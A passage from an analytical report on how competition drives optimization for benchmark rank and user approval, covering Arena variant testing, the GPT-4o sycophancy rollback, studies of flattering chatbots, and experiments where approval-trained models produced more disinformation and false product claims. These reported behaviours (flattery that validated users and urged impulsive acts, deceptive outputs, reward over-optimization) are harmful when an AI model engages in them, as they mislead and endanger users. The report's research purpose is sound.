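|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with an uncertainty range of about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10 if these are the usual 95% ranges. Four other models ranked between the two copies. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

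On the usual rating scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%. When many models have similar ratings, that difference can move a model several places in the ranking.

Arena and the researchers disagree about how large the effect is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulated gain, about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The gain does depend on that spread. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while 100 points from 10 variants implies about 65. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points by the same calculation.

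Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's uncertainty ranges, but a provider that picks the highest score still benefits from this kind of random variation.

Its better argument is that the overstatement shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. If the chosen model keeps its 3,000 test votes and receives 3,000 more after release, an overstatement of 20 points falls to about 10. However, the score may still be inflated during the first days after release, when a new model gets the most attention.

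Arena also says that private testing helps providers find their best models. The variants probably differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error were also 10, the top-scoring of 27 variants would appear about 28 points better than average but would really be about 14 points better. New votes would remove only the other 14 points, which come from measurement error. Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so how much Meta or Google gained is unknown.

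Even the real part of the gain is only a gain in votes. If visitors prefer longer or more flattering answers, the provider that tests the most variants is most likely to find one that gives such answers. Unlike hidden software tests, Arena's votes would not show that true quality had fallen. Competition for votes can therefore push a provider past the hacking threshold while its rank keeps improving.

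Training on Arena's data may have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions. Gains on other tasks were limited. Arena replied that the result does not show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge. Testing more variants also gives a provider more Arena data. Cohere's share of the questions visitors asked rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

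Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private score and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. In the table above, testing three variants instead of 27 reduces the overstatement from 20 points to 8.5. In its first public reply, Arena said that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this did not address a provider's ability to test dozens of models and choose the best.

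Arena has adopted part of the remedy. Under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, providers may still test several variants privately and receive the results in private. If a provider later releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

### What customers receive

Developers often achieved their highest published scores with settings or model versions that customers could not use. Anthropic said the parallel sampling it used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not available in the deployed model. Interconnects criticized the Claude 4 announcement for including scores from a version users could not access, and argued that the only practical comparison is between models as customers will use them. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the version ARC Prize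 had tested.

Llama 4 is the clearest case of a ranked model differing from the released one. Meta announced a leaderboard score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customized "to optimize for human preference". When they added the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The case shows a provider optimizing for votes, but the operators' statement does not explain how Meta customized the model.

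Arena now requires providers to confirm in writing that a model they offer early on the site is identical to the one they will release, and it removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. It lists only models the public can use, but providers may choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

In 2026, providers also offered effort settings for their models, with higher effort usually meaning longer reasoning before a single answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Arena added Claude Opus 5 in July at both "high" and "max" effort, and GPT-6 Astra in September at "max". The log has no scores, so readers cannot tell from it how many points the higher setting gained. They also cannot tell from a label such as "max" whether the provider draws several answers and selects one, but they can see that one model can have more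 than one score.

Epoch AI, a research institute, found no evidence that developers had inflated their GPQA scores by majority voting over undisclosed samples. It compared the developers' own scores with scores from its standardized runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The developers' scores were 0.7 points higher on average, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI's own scores had errors of 2 to 3 points, so the test could have missed a 4-point inflation in a single model.

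Some deployers reject heavy sampling because of its cost. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports that the company tried majority voting among attempts and dropped it because the extra cost was "not realistic for real-world usage". A company can afford 256 samples for each of a few hundred benchmark questions much more easily than for every customer request. Competition for rank can therefore raise the optimization strength used for published scores long before it raises the strength that customers receive.

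### Reporting cost and configuration

A leaderboard can weaken the incentive to add samples by showing or limiting their cost. ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a computing limit of $10,000. The o3 run with 6 samples per task cost $2,680 and took first place. The run with 1,024 samples per task scored 11.8 points higher but cost $456,000, so it did not qualify. On a leaderboard that ranked only by score, it would have placed above the cheaper run. After the test, ARC Prize required reported results to include efficiency, such as computing cost, so readers can decide whether the higher score is worth 170 times the price.

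Scores can also change a great deal without any selection by reward. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's context-management features, which control what information the model keeps in view as it works. The 37-point gap is evidence that configuration matters, but not that OpenAI selected harder among outputs. ARC Prize treats the standard result as the one for comparing models.

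ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark measures whether a system completes a level and how many actions it takes compared with people. This penalizes brute-force trial and error inside the environment, but not sampling many possible moves internally and acting on only one. Action counts therefore cannot replace reports of computing cost.

Smaller differences in method can matter as much as extra samples. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that model performance improved significantly after Epoch AI upgraded its testing software and token limits in February 2026. In the Claude 4 comparison, Anthropic noted that OpenAI's scores covered only 477 of the 500 problems. If a model solved 72.5% of all 500 but none of the 23 omitted problems, leaving those out would raise its score to 76.0%. That increase of 3.5 percentage points is about half of what Anthropic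 gained from high compute.

A provider can therefore report its harness and problem set honestly but omit how many answers it sampled and how it chose among them. Reporting the cost per task would help reveal heavy sampling, since 1,024 samples cost about 170 times as much as six of the same length.

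## Competition for user approval

A developer that competes for users' approval gets no warning when it has selected too hard, whereas one that competes on a benchmark with hidden tests sees its score fall. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother can rate the answer, but no program can check whether the answer was right. The developer also earns its money from approval, because users who like the answers come back and keep paying, even if the answers were bad for them.

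The tilted distribution makes this precise. Let r be the approval an answer gets and t its true quality. Differentiating the two averages with respect to β gives

d E[r] / dβ = Var(r)

d E[t] / dβ = Cov(t, r)

where the variance and covariance are over answers drawn from the tilted distribution at that β. A variance is never negative, so average approval rises with β until only the best-liked answers are left. The covariance turns negative beyond the hacking threshold, and true quality falls. A developer paid for true quality would stop there, but one paid for approval gains by going further.

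When optimization for user approval is weak, the two developers' interests align, because selecting answers by approval probably improves them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The developers' interests begin to conflict when users start to reward answers for something other than quality, such as agreement.

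### Training on approval

Developers can train the model to write well-liked answers, which avoids sampling extra ones. If they use reinforcement learning and penalise KL divergence from the starting model, the optimum is the tilted distribution with approval as the reward. A single answer from a model trained to this optimum is distributed like the output of soft best-of-n on the original model, at the same β and with very large n. Training on approval therefore raises the same optimization strength as selecting by approval, although real training only approximates the optimum.

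Tilts from training and deployment add up. If training tilts the model by β₁ and the deployer then selects at β₂ with the same reward, users get the original model tilted by β₁ + β₂. The same happens over a series of updates if each one starts from the previous model and drift is measured from that model. Ten updates at β = 1 amount to β = 10, though none looks strong on its own.

Developers usually combine approval with other signals. Suppose a quality signal has weight 1 − w and approval has weight w. The tilt is then exp(β(1 − w)·quality)·exp(βw·approval), so a larger w raises the strength on approval and lowers it on quality. For illustration, take a model that gives a flattering answer 20% of the time and a candid one otherwise. The quality signal scores the candid answer 0.2 higher, approval scores the flattering one 0.3 higher, and β is 10:

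| Weight on approval (w) | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 40% |

At w = 0.4 the two signals cancel, and training no longer reduces flattery. β, the overall strength of training, is the same in every row, so a developer that monitored only β would miss the change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models used in ChatGPT, by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changing how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

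Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and A/B tests with a small number of users seemed to show that people liked it. A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company chose to launch because of the positive signals from users rather than hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone.

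The A/B tests could hardly have caught this fault, because they measured approval, which the update had optimized for more strongly. When a developer evaluates a model on the same proxy used to train it, over-optimization appears as an improvement.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

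How much of the flattery came from the ratings signal is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change may have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so some of the flattery may have come from that message rather than from the ratings.

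OpenAI's account also omits the weight of the ratings signal and the KL divergence. It covers only training, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI also selected among several answers by predicted approval when responding to users. The episode is evidence that a developer can exceed the safe level by training on approval, but it doesn't establish the optimization strength at which this happened.

### Usage targets and the choice of model

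*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), compared OpenAI's change to ChatGPT with turning a dial that inadvertently destabilized some users' minds. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but that managers overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI also attributes the decision to the A/B results but describes a much vaguer warning.

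According to The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success for ChatGPT. Releasing whichever version has the highest return rate is best-of-n selection among whole models, as on Arena, except that the developer profits directly from the quantity it selects on.

The pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025, OpenAI executives declared a "code orange", according to a New York Times report cited by Gizmodo. They said that ChatGPT faced intense competition and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and they set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Around then, OpenAI also announced that it would relax some restrictions and let its chatbots have more "personality".

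In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that his memo delayed work on AI agents and advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT, but does not specify which improvements came first. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes the memo as calling for "better use of user signals". The newspaper takes this to mean relying more on data such as users' one-click feedback instead of evaluations by professionals. It adds that such training had significantly raised the number of daily users, and that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with its worst effects.

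In a post with the same title, the blogger ziyunli quotes another passage from the article, which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices in side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. People preferred prerelease versions that relied heavily on this training, but those versions improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning.

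These reports come closest to direct evidence that competition leads companies to optimize harder for user approval. OpenAI had already released and withdrawn an over-optimized model, and months later its chief executive responded to rivals by asking for "better use" of the same kind of data. However, the reports cover only one company and rely largely on leaks and unnamed sources. "Better use" could also mean cleaner data or better safeguards rather than giving the data more weight.

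The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers deliberately trained chatbots to flatter users after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

### Whether users prefer flattery

Optimizing for user approval would be safe if users disliked flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; extended version in *Science*, 2026) tested whether they do. It first measured how often a user's actions were endorsed by 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and seven with publicly available weights.

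Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that, in the published version of the study, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This average covers two sets of questions. For general requests for advice, the preprint puts the human rate at 39% and the models' rate 47% higher. The other set is 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The human rate there was zero because the researchers chose only posts whose top comment blamed the writer. The models cleared the writer in 51% of them. A relative increase from zero is undefined, so the 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed the user in about 86% of the general cases.

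The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The models had to reply with one of two verdicts, and the sample contained only posts where humans had found the writer guilty. A model that answered at random would have cleared the writer 50% of the time, so poor moral judgment could produce the same figure as flattery. The general advice questions do not have this problem, but the researchers counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which typically left 885 of the 3,027 questions for each model.

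They then ran experiments on how people react. In the first, 804 participants read a dilemma and an AI's verdict on it, and imagined themselves in the situation. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each participant got either a flattering or a critical AI. The figures compare the flattering version with the critical one:

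| Outcome | Imagined dilemma | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

The published version has 2,405 participants, after the researchers added another experiment with imagined dilemmas. In it they told people whether the advice came from a human or an AI, and knowing it came from an AI did not reduce its influence. The Decoder also reports that when participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had talked to the critical AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the flattering one.

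In the live chat, people rated the flattering AI's answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. This preference is large enough to matter to a developer who tilts a model toward higher-rated answers. If two individual answers differ by this average gap, a tilt of strength β multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.46β), which is about 1.6 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 5.

This comparison probably exaggerates the preference for flattery over honesty. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the conflict was. Participants were choosing between an AI that always sided with them and one that always condemned them, and they may have preferred a fair adviser to both. The design also affects the results on apologies, since an AI that insists a person was wrong may push them to apologize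 more than they should. The live conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so being more willing to apologize was not always better.

Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions after one conversation, not whether they made up with anyone or returned to the chatbot. All the participants were English speakers in the United States. They called the flattering AI objective or fair about as often as the critical one. This helps explain why user approval doesn't correct for flattery, since users can't mark an answer down for flattery they don't recognize.

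### Training models to win over an audience

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, El and Zou (2025) trained models on approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they used simulated audiences in three kinds of competition. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them.

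El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce whichever of two messages most of the simulated people preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each simulated person had thought of the messages. They then compared each trained model with the original on 1,024 new cases per task, using GPT-4o to check the messages for false product claims, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

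El and Zou report that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The sales figure is the trained model's win rate above an even 50%, meaning its pitch beat the original model's in 56.3% of comparisons.

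The sales figures pair a gain and a harm from different training methods, and the election figures pair results from different models. The table keeps each model and method together:

| Task, model and method | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
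| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The sales result is very weak because the 14% increase is about three more pitches in 1,024, and the trained and original models had the same rate in two of the three rounds of checking. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose much more clearly, from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's posts gained engagement while their disinformation fell.

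In one sales pitch, a model trained with text feedback wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a material the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, another put the death toll at 80 when the source article said at least 78. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

Their training applied very little optimization strength. It kept the better of two messages, and this best-of-2 selection can at most double the probability of any kind of output and moves the distribution by about 0.2 nats. Yet disinformation in Qwen's posts rose 2.4-fold with rejection fine-tuning and 2.9-fold with text feedback. The counts are small, but they suggest that training a model on selected answers can shift its outputs further than selection alone would. The n-fold limit on best-of-n selection protects only deployers who select among answers without training on them.

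El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Some of the harm may therefore come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the audience's preferences.

They then repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by biographies. The gains in win rate were similar or larger on average, and false product claims and populism still increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. How much harm competition produces seems to depend heavily on the audience.

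A simulated customer can check a pitch only against the information available to the language model playing the customer, and it never receives the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could use outside knowledge to penalize false claims. They also tested one trained Llama model on human judges, who chose its product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in appeal seems to carry over to people. But the judges never received the product either, so the test did not measure returns, complaints or lost trust.

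### What holds approval-seeking back

Backlash is the most visible limit. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and giving more weight to testers' impressions. These measures add a second proxy that does not depend on users' approval. If the tests are good, they would work much like hidden tests on a coding benchmark.

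However, backlash works only when users notice the problem. The problem with the April model was obvious enough for OpenAI to see it in two days, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not recognize the flattery as bias. A developer could therefore avoid a scandal by keeping optimization just below the strength that users notice, even if it is still above the safe level.

Legal liability could help with the less visible cases. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over claims that ChatGPT validated a teenager's suicidal thoughts, and Google faces one over claims that its Gemini chatbot drove a man to suicide. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, so a company whose model invents product features may be breaking the law. But El and Zou note that the public usually bears such harms unless a court holds the company responsible. They also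 found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election data but had no comparable block for sales or social media.

Reducing flattery may not be technically difficult. Cheng's team found that it could modify models to flatter less, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. But a developer that reduces flattery may still lose users' approval to a rival that doesn't.

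It is uncertain whether chatbots flatter less than they did in April 2025. Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025, and their averages across the 11 models show no trend over time. They tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the ratings-based update, so the flattery did not begin with that update.

Some users have since complained that newer models are too cold. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, less warm (Fortune, 2026). An earlier protest had led OpenAI to keep the model. According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimates at about 100,000 people. This group is too small to show what most users want, and the figure leaves out people who liked GPT-4o's manner but had moved to a newer model.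 OpenAI kept to its plan despite the protests, so it was willing to lose the approval of at least the users most attached to GPT-4o.

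## Computing cost as a limit on strength

A deployer that selects for approval or rank still pays for every answer it generates. Best-of-n sampling costs about n times as much as generating a single answer, but the gain in proxy score grows far more slowly. If proxy scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n scores lies roughly σ·√(2 ln n) above the average when n is large. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 multiplies the cost by 100 and the gain by about 1.5.

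Under strong assumptions about the scores, best-of-n approximates a tilted distribution whose inverse temperature β also grows roughly as √(2 ln n), according to *Sample, Don't Search* (2025). By the paper's formula, doubling the β of best-of-10 takes nearly 300 samples, and doubling it again takes tens of millions.

### Where another doubling stops paying

The best n depends on the cost of an answer and the value of a better one. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists a rate of $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, so a 500-token chat answer costs half a cent. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages, the company receives 3.3 cents per message. Suppose, generously, that an answer one standard deviation better than average is worth that whole amount to the company.

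For a valuable task, *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports what it costs to run agents that work with data, at list prices of October 6, 2026. One run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46. Suppose the task is an analysis for a company planning a takeover, and one standard deviation of quality is worth $1,000. The table ignores the cost of scoring and of reading the prompt:

| Doubling | Chat: added cost | Chat: added value | Analysis: added cost | Analysis: added value |
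|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.5¢ | 1.9¢ | $8 | $564 |
| 2 to 4 | 1¢ | 1.6¢ | $17 | $465 |
| 4 to 8 | 2¢ | 1.3¢ | $34 | $394 |
| 8 to 16 | 4¢ | 1.1¢ | $68 | $342 |
| 16 to 32 | 8¢ | 1.0¢ | $135 | $304 |
| 32 to 64 | 16¢ | 0.9¢ | $271 | $274 |
| 64 to 128 | 32¢ | 0.8¢ | $541 | $251 |

The chat company should stop at four samples, while the analysis is worth 64, although the last doubling is worth barely more than it costs. A cheaper model can justify many more samples. A run with GLM, an open-weight model, cost $0.055, and at that price the analysis would be worth 4,096 samples if the quality of GLM's answers varied as much as the more expensive model's.

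More generally, one extra sample adds about 1/(n·√(2 ln n)) standard deviations. If v is the value of one standard deviation and c the cost of an answer, the best n therefore satisfies

n·√(2 ln n) ≈ v/c

This gives 4 samples for the chat request and about 43 for the analysis (the table lists 64 because it considers only doublings). If answers became ten times cheaper, the best n would rise to about 26 for chat and 345 for the analysis, adding about 2 nats of drift in each case.

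These calculations count the whole gain in proxy reward as a gain in true quality, so a deployer paid for true quality would stop optimizing earlier than one paid for approval.

Computing cost limits optimization strength less when a verifier can recognize a correct answer. If a correct answer is worth V and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the next attempt has an expected value of p·V until one succeeds. A deployer that draws one answer at a time should therefore continue as long as p·V exceeds the cost per attempt, c. If V is $10,000 and each attempt costs $8.46, another attempt is worthwhile even if only one in 1,000 succeeds. Failures are evidence that p is lower than the deployer thought, so in practice it would eventually give up.

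Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time. With five independent attempts and a perfect verifier, at least one attempt would succeed 97% of the time, for about 15% of the human cost. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so the success rate would be lower, but a deployer can afford far more than five attempts on such tasks.

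### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-n wastes most of its computing on answers that the deployer throws away. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that reduces this waste by stopping poor answers part-way. The program starts up to several thousand answers at once on a single GPU. When the GPU's memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the program stops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, such as the bottom half. The rest continue until memory fills again, and the process repeats. The program then returns the finished answer with the highest score.

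The method works because a partial answer's score predicts its final score. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 1,000 answers to a prompt. Halting every answer whose score at 256 tokens was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85% of the tokens and returned the same winner. Nobody knows that cutoff in advance, so the method sometimes halts an answer that would have won.

On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, plain best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the proxy reward that early rejection reached on one. Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare both methods' answers with those from best-of-120. Averaged over three models, best-of-3,840 won 62.9% of the comparisons and early rejection won 66.2%. Doubling best-of-n from 1,920 to 3,840 samples added only 0.4 percentage points to its win rate.

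The benefit was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only one of the three models already tuned to follow instructions. Its answers were shorter, which left fewer chances to reject, and best-of-3,840 won only 53.4% of comparisons against best-of-120. Some of the measured savings may also come from better software, because the baseline used a standard library function while Sun and colleagues built a more efficient system for their own method. A chat service with short answers is therefore likely to save much less than 16-fold. With a full 16-fold saving, the best n in the chat example would rise from 4 to about 39.

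*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) applies early rejection to mathematical reasoning, using scorers that judge individual steps. A 7-billion-parameter scorer cut arithmetic operations by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering accuracy. The paper also proves, under mild assumptions, that the chance of wrongly rejecting the best answer shrinks exponentially with the length of the partial answer.

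Scoring also takes compute, however. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a scorer of finished answers runs once per answer, while the compute needed for a step-by-step scorer grows with the number of steps times the number of candidates. Better scorers can also be slower. In *C2* (2026), a reward model that first writes its own grading criteria took about 3.6 seconds to judge an example on one GPU, compared with 1.6 seconds for a reasoning reward model that doesn't write criteria.

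The n-fold limit on harmful outputs still holds under early rejection, but n now counts every answer the program starts, including those it rejects. A deployer who could previously run 120 answers may now start 5,000, which raises the limit accordingly.

### Paying once by training

A deployer can avoid the repeated computation through distillation, which trains the model to write, in one attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-n would have picked. The simplest version draws n answers to each training prompt and fine-tunes the model on the best one. Sun and colleagues credit a procedure of this kind with a key role in aligning Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and developers still use it. In *C2*, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the best of eight answers had a 72.6% win rate on ArenaHard when the slower reward model chose the answers, compared with 70.4% when the faster one did.

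A deployer that applies best-of-16 to 100,000 training prompts generates 1.6 million answers. At an illustrative half a cent each, these cost $8,000, plus the computing for fine-tuning. Selecting at the time of each request instead adds 15 answers per request, so it costs more than the training data after about 107,000 requests. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that costs limit how far a deployer can scale up the computing spent on each request, but that it can spread the cost of training over all its usage.

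Estimates for other kinds of training give a less favourable rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that cutting the compute per answer tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Their figure covers several ways of moving computation from use to training, including training a model for longer than usual, so it does not apply directly to best-of-n. A deployer with enough users would still accept that rate.

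*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution. Fine-tuning on the winning answers pushes the model to cover every answer that best-of-n might give, which can spread it over too many. The opposite objective penalizes answers that best-of-n would rarely give, which can make the model collapse onto a few. *BOND* combines the two objectives. Gui and colleagues instead train on the best and worst of n answers together, and report high win rates with little change in other features of the answers.

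### How strength compounds

Distillation also lets a deployer build on its earlier selection. Let F(r) be the probability that one answer from the base model scores at most r, and suppose that no two answers tie. The best of m answers scores at most r only if all m do, so its distribution function is F(r)^m. Now suppose that training has reproduced the best-of-m distribution perfectly. The best of n answers from this new model scores at most r with probability

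(F(r)^m)^n = F(r)^(nm)

This is the distribution function for the best of nm answers from the original model. Since scores never tie, each score belongs to one answer, so the two procedures return the same answers with the same probabilities.

After three perfect rounds of best-of-16, a single draw from the model is equivalent to best-of-4,096:

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent n | Draws per training prompt, in total | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
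|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 256 | 32 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 48 | 7.32 |

The deployer draws 48 answers per training prompt instead of 4,096. Smaller rounds need even fewer. Twelve rounds of best-of-2 reach the equivalent of best-of-4,096 with only 24 draws. If the deployer then runs best-of-4 on live requests, users get the equivalent of best-of-16,384.

With k rounds of best-of-n and distillation, the expected top score is about σ·√(2k·ln n), so it grows as the square root of the number of rounds. Without distillation, it grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the compute used. More rounds also raise the maximum probability of a harmful output. With n = 16, that maximum is 16 times the base probability after one perfect round and 4,096 times after three.

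### How real distillation falls short

A trained model only approximates its target. If each round of best-of-16 achieved only the effect of best-of-8, three rounds would be equivalent to best-of-512 instead of best-of-4,096. That is an eightfold difference in samples but a difference of only about 2 nats in drift.

Sessa and colleagues tested repeated distillation on a model that writes one-sentence summaries of news articles. In a single round of best-of-n distillation with n at 4, 8 or 16, proxy reward levelled off, sooner for smaller n. With repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4, proxy reward kept rising, and it was about the same as in the single-round runs at a given KL divergence. Sessa and colleagues started a new round every 1,000 training steps, whether or not the model had matched its target, so the experiment confirms that strength accumulates over rounds but not that it multiplies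 exactly.

Ranking errors are another source of loss, and they matter more as n grows because best-of-n raises an answer's rank to the power n − 1. With 16 comparison answers per prompt, a trainer can barely distinguish the top 5% from the top 1%. J-BOND, Sessa and colleagues' practical version, uses only two. It penalizes an answer that scores below both and treats all other answers alike.

J-BOND also has no separate rounds. It compares the model with a slowly moving average of its own recent versions and trains it towards the better of two answers from that average. Proxy reward and KL divergence both kept rising throughout training. Sessa and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose n in advance, but the number of training steps then sets the optimization strength, and the method does not specify when to stop. They warn that too large an n eventually causes over-optimization,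 but their training curves do not include true reward.

Google used J-BOND to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 and several related open-weight models. An optional penalty for drifting from the moving average made the model move away from its starting point more slowly and earn more reward at the same distance from it.

The ceiling of nm times the base probability holds only for a model that matches its target exactly, so falling short of the target does not make the result safer.

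### Falling prices and rising bills

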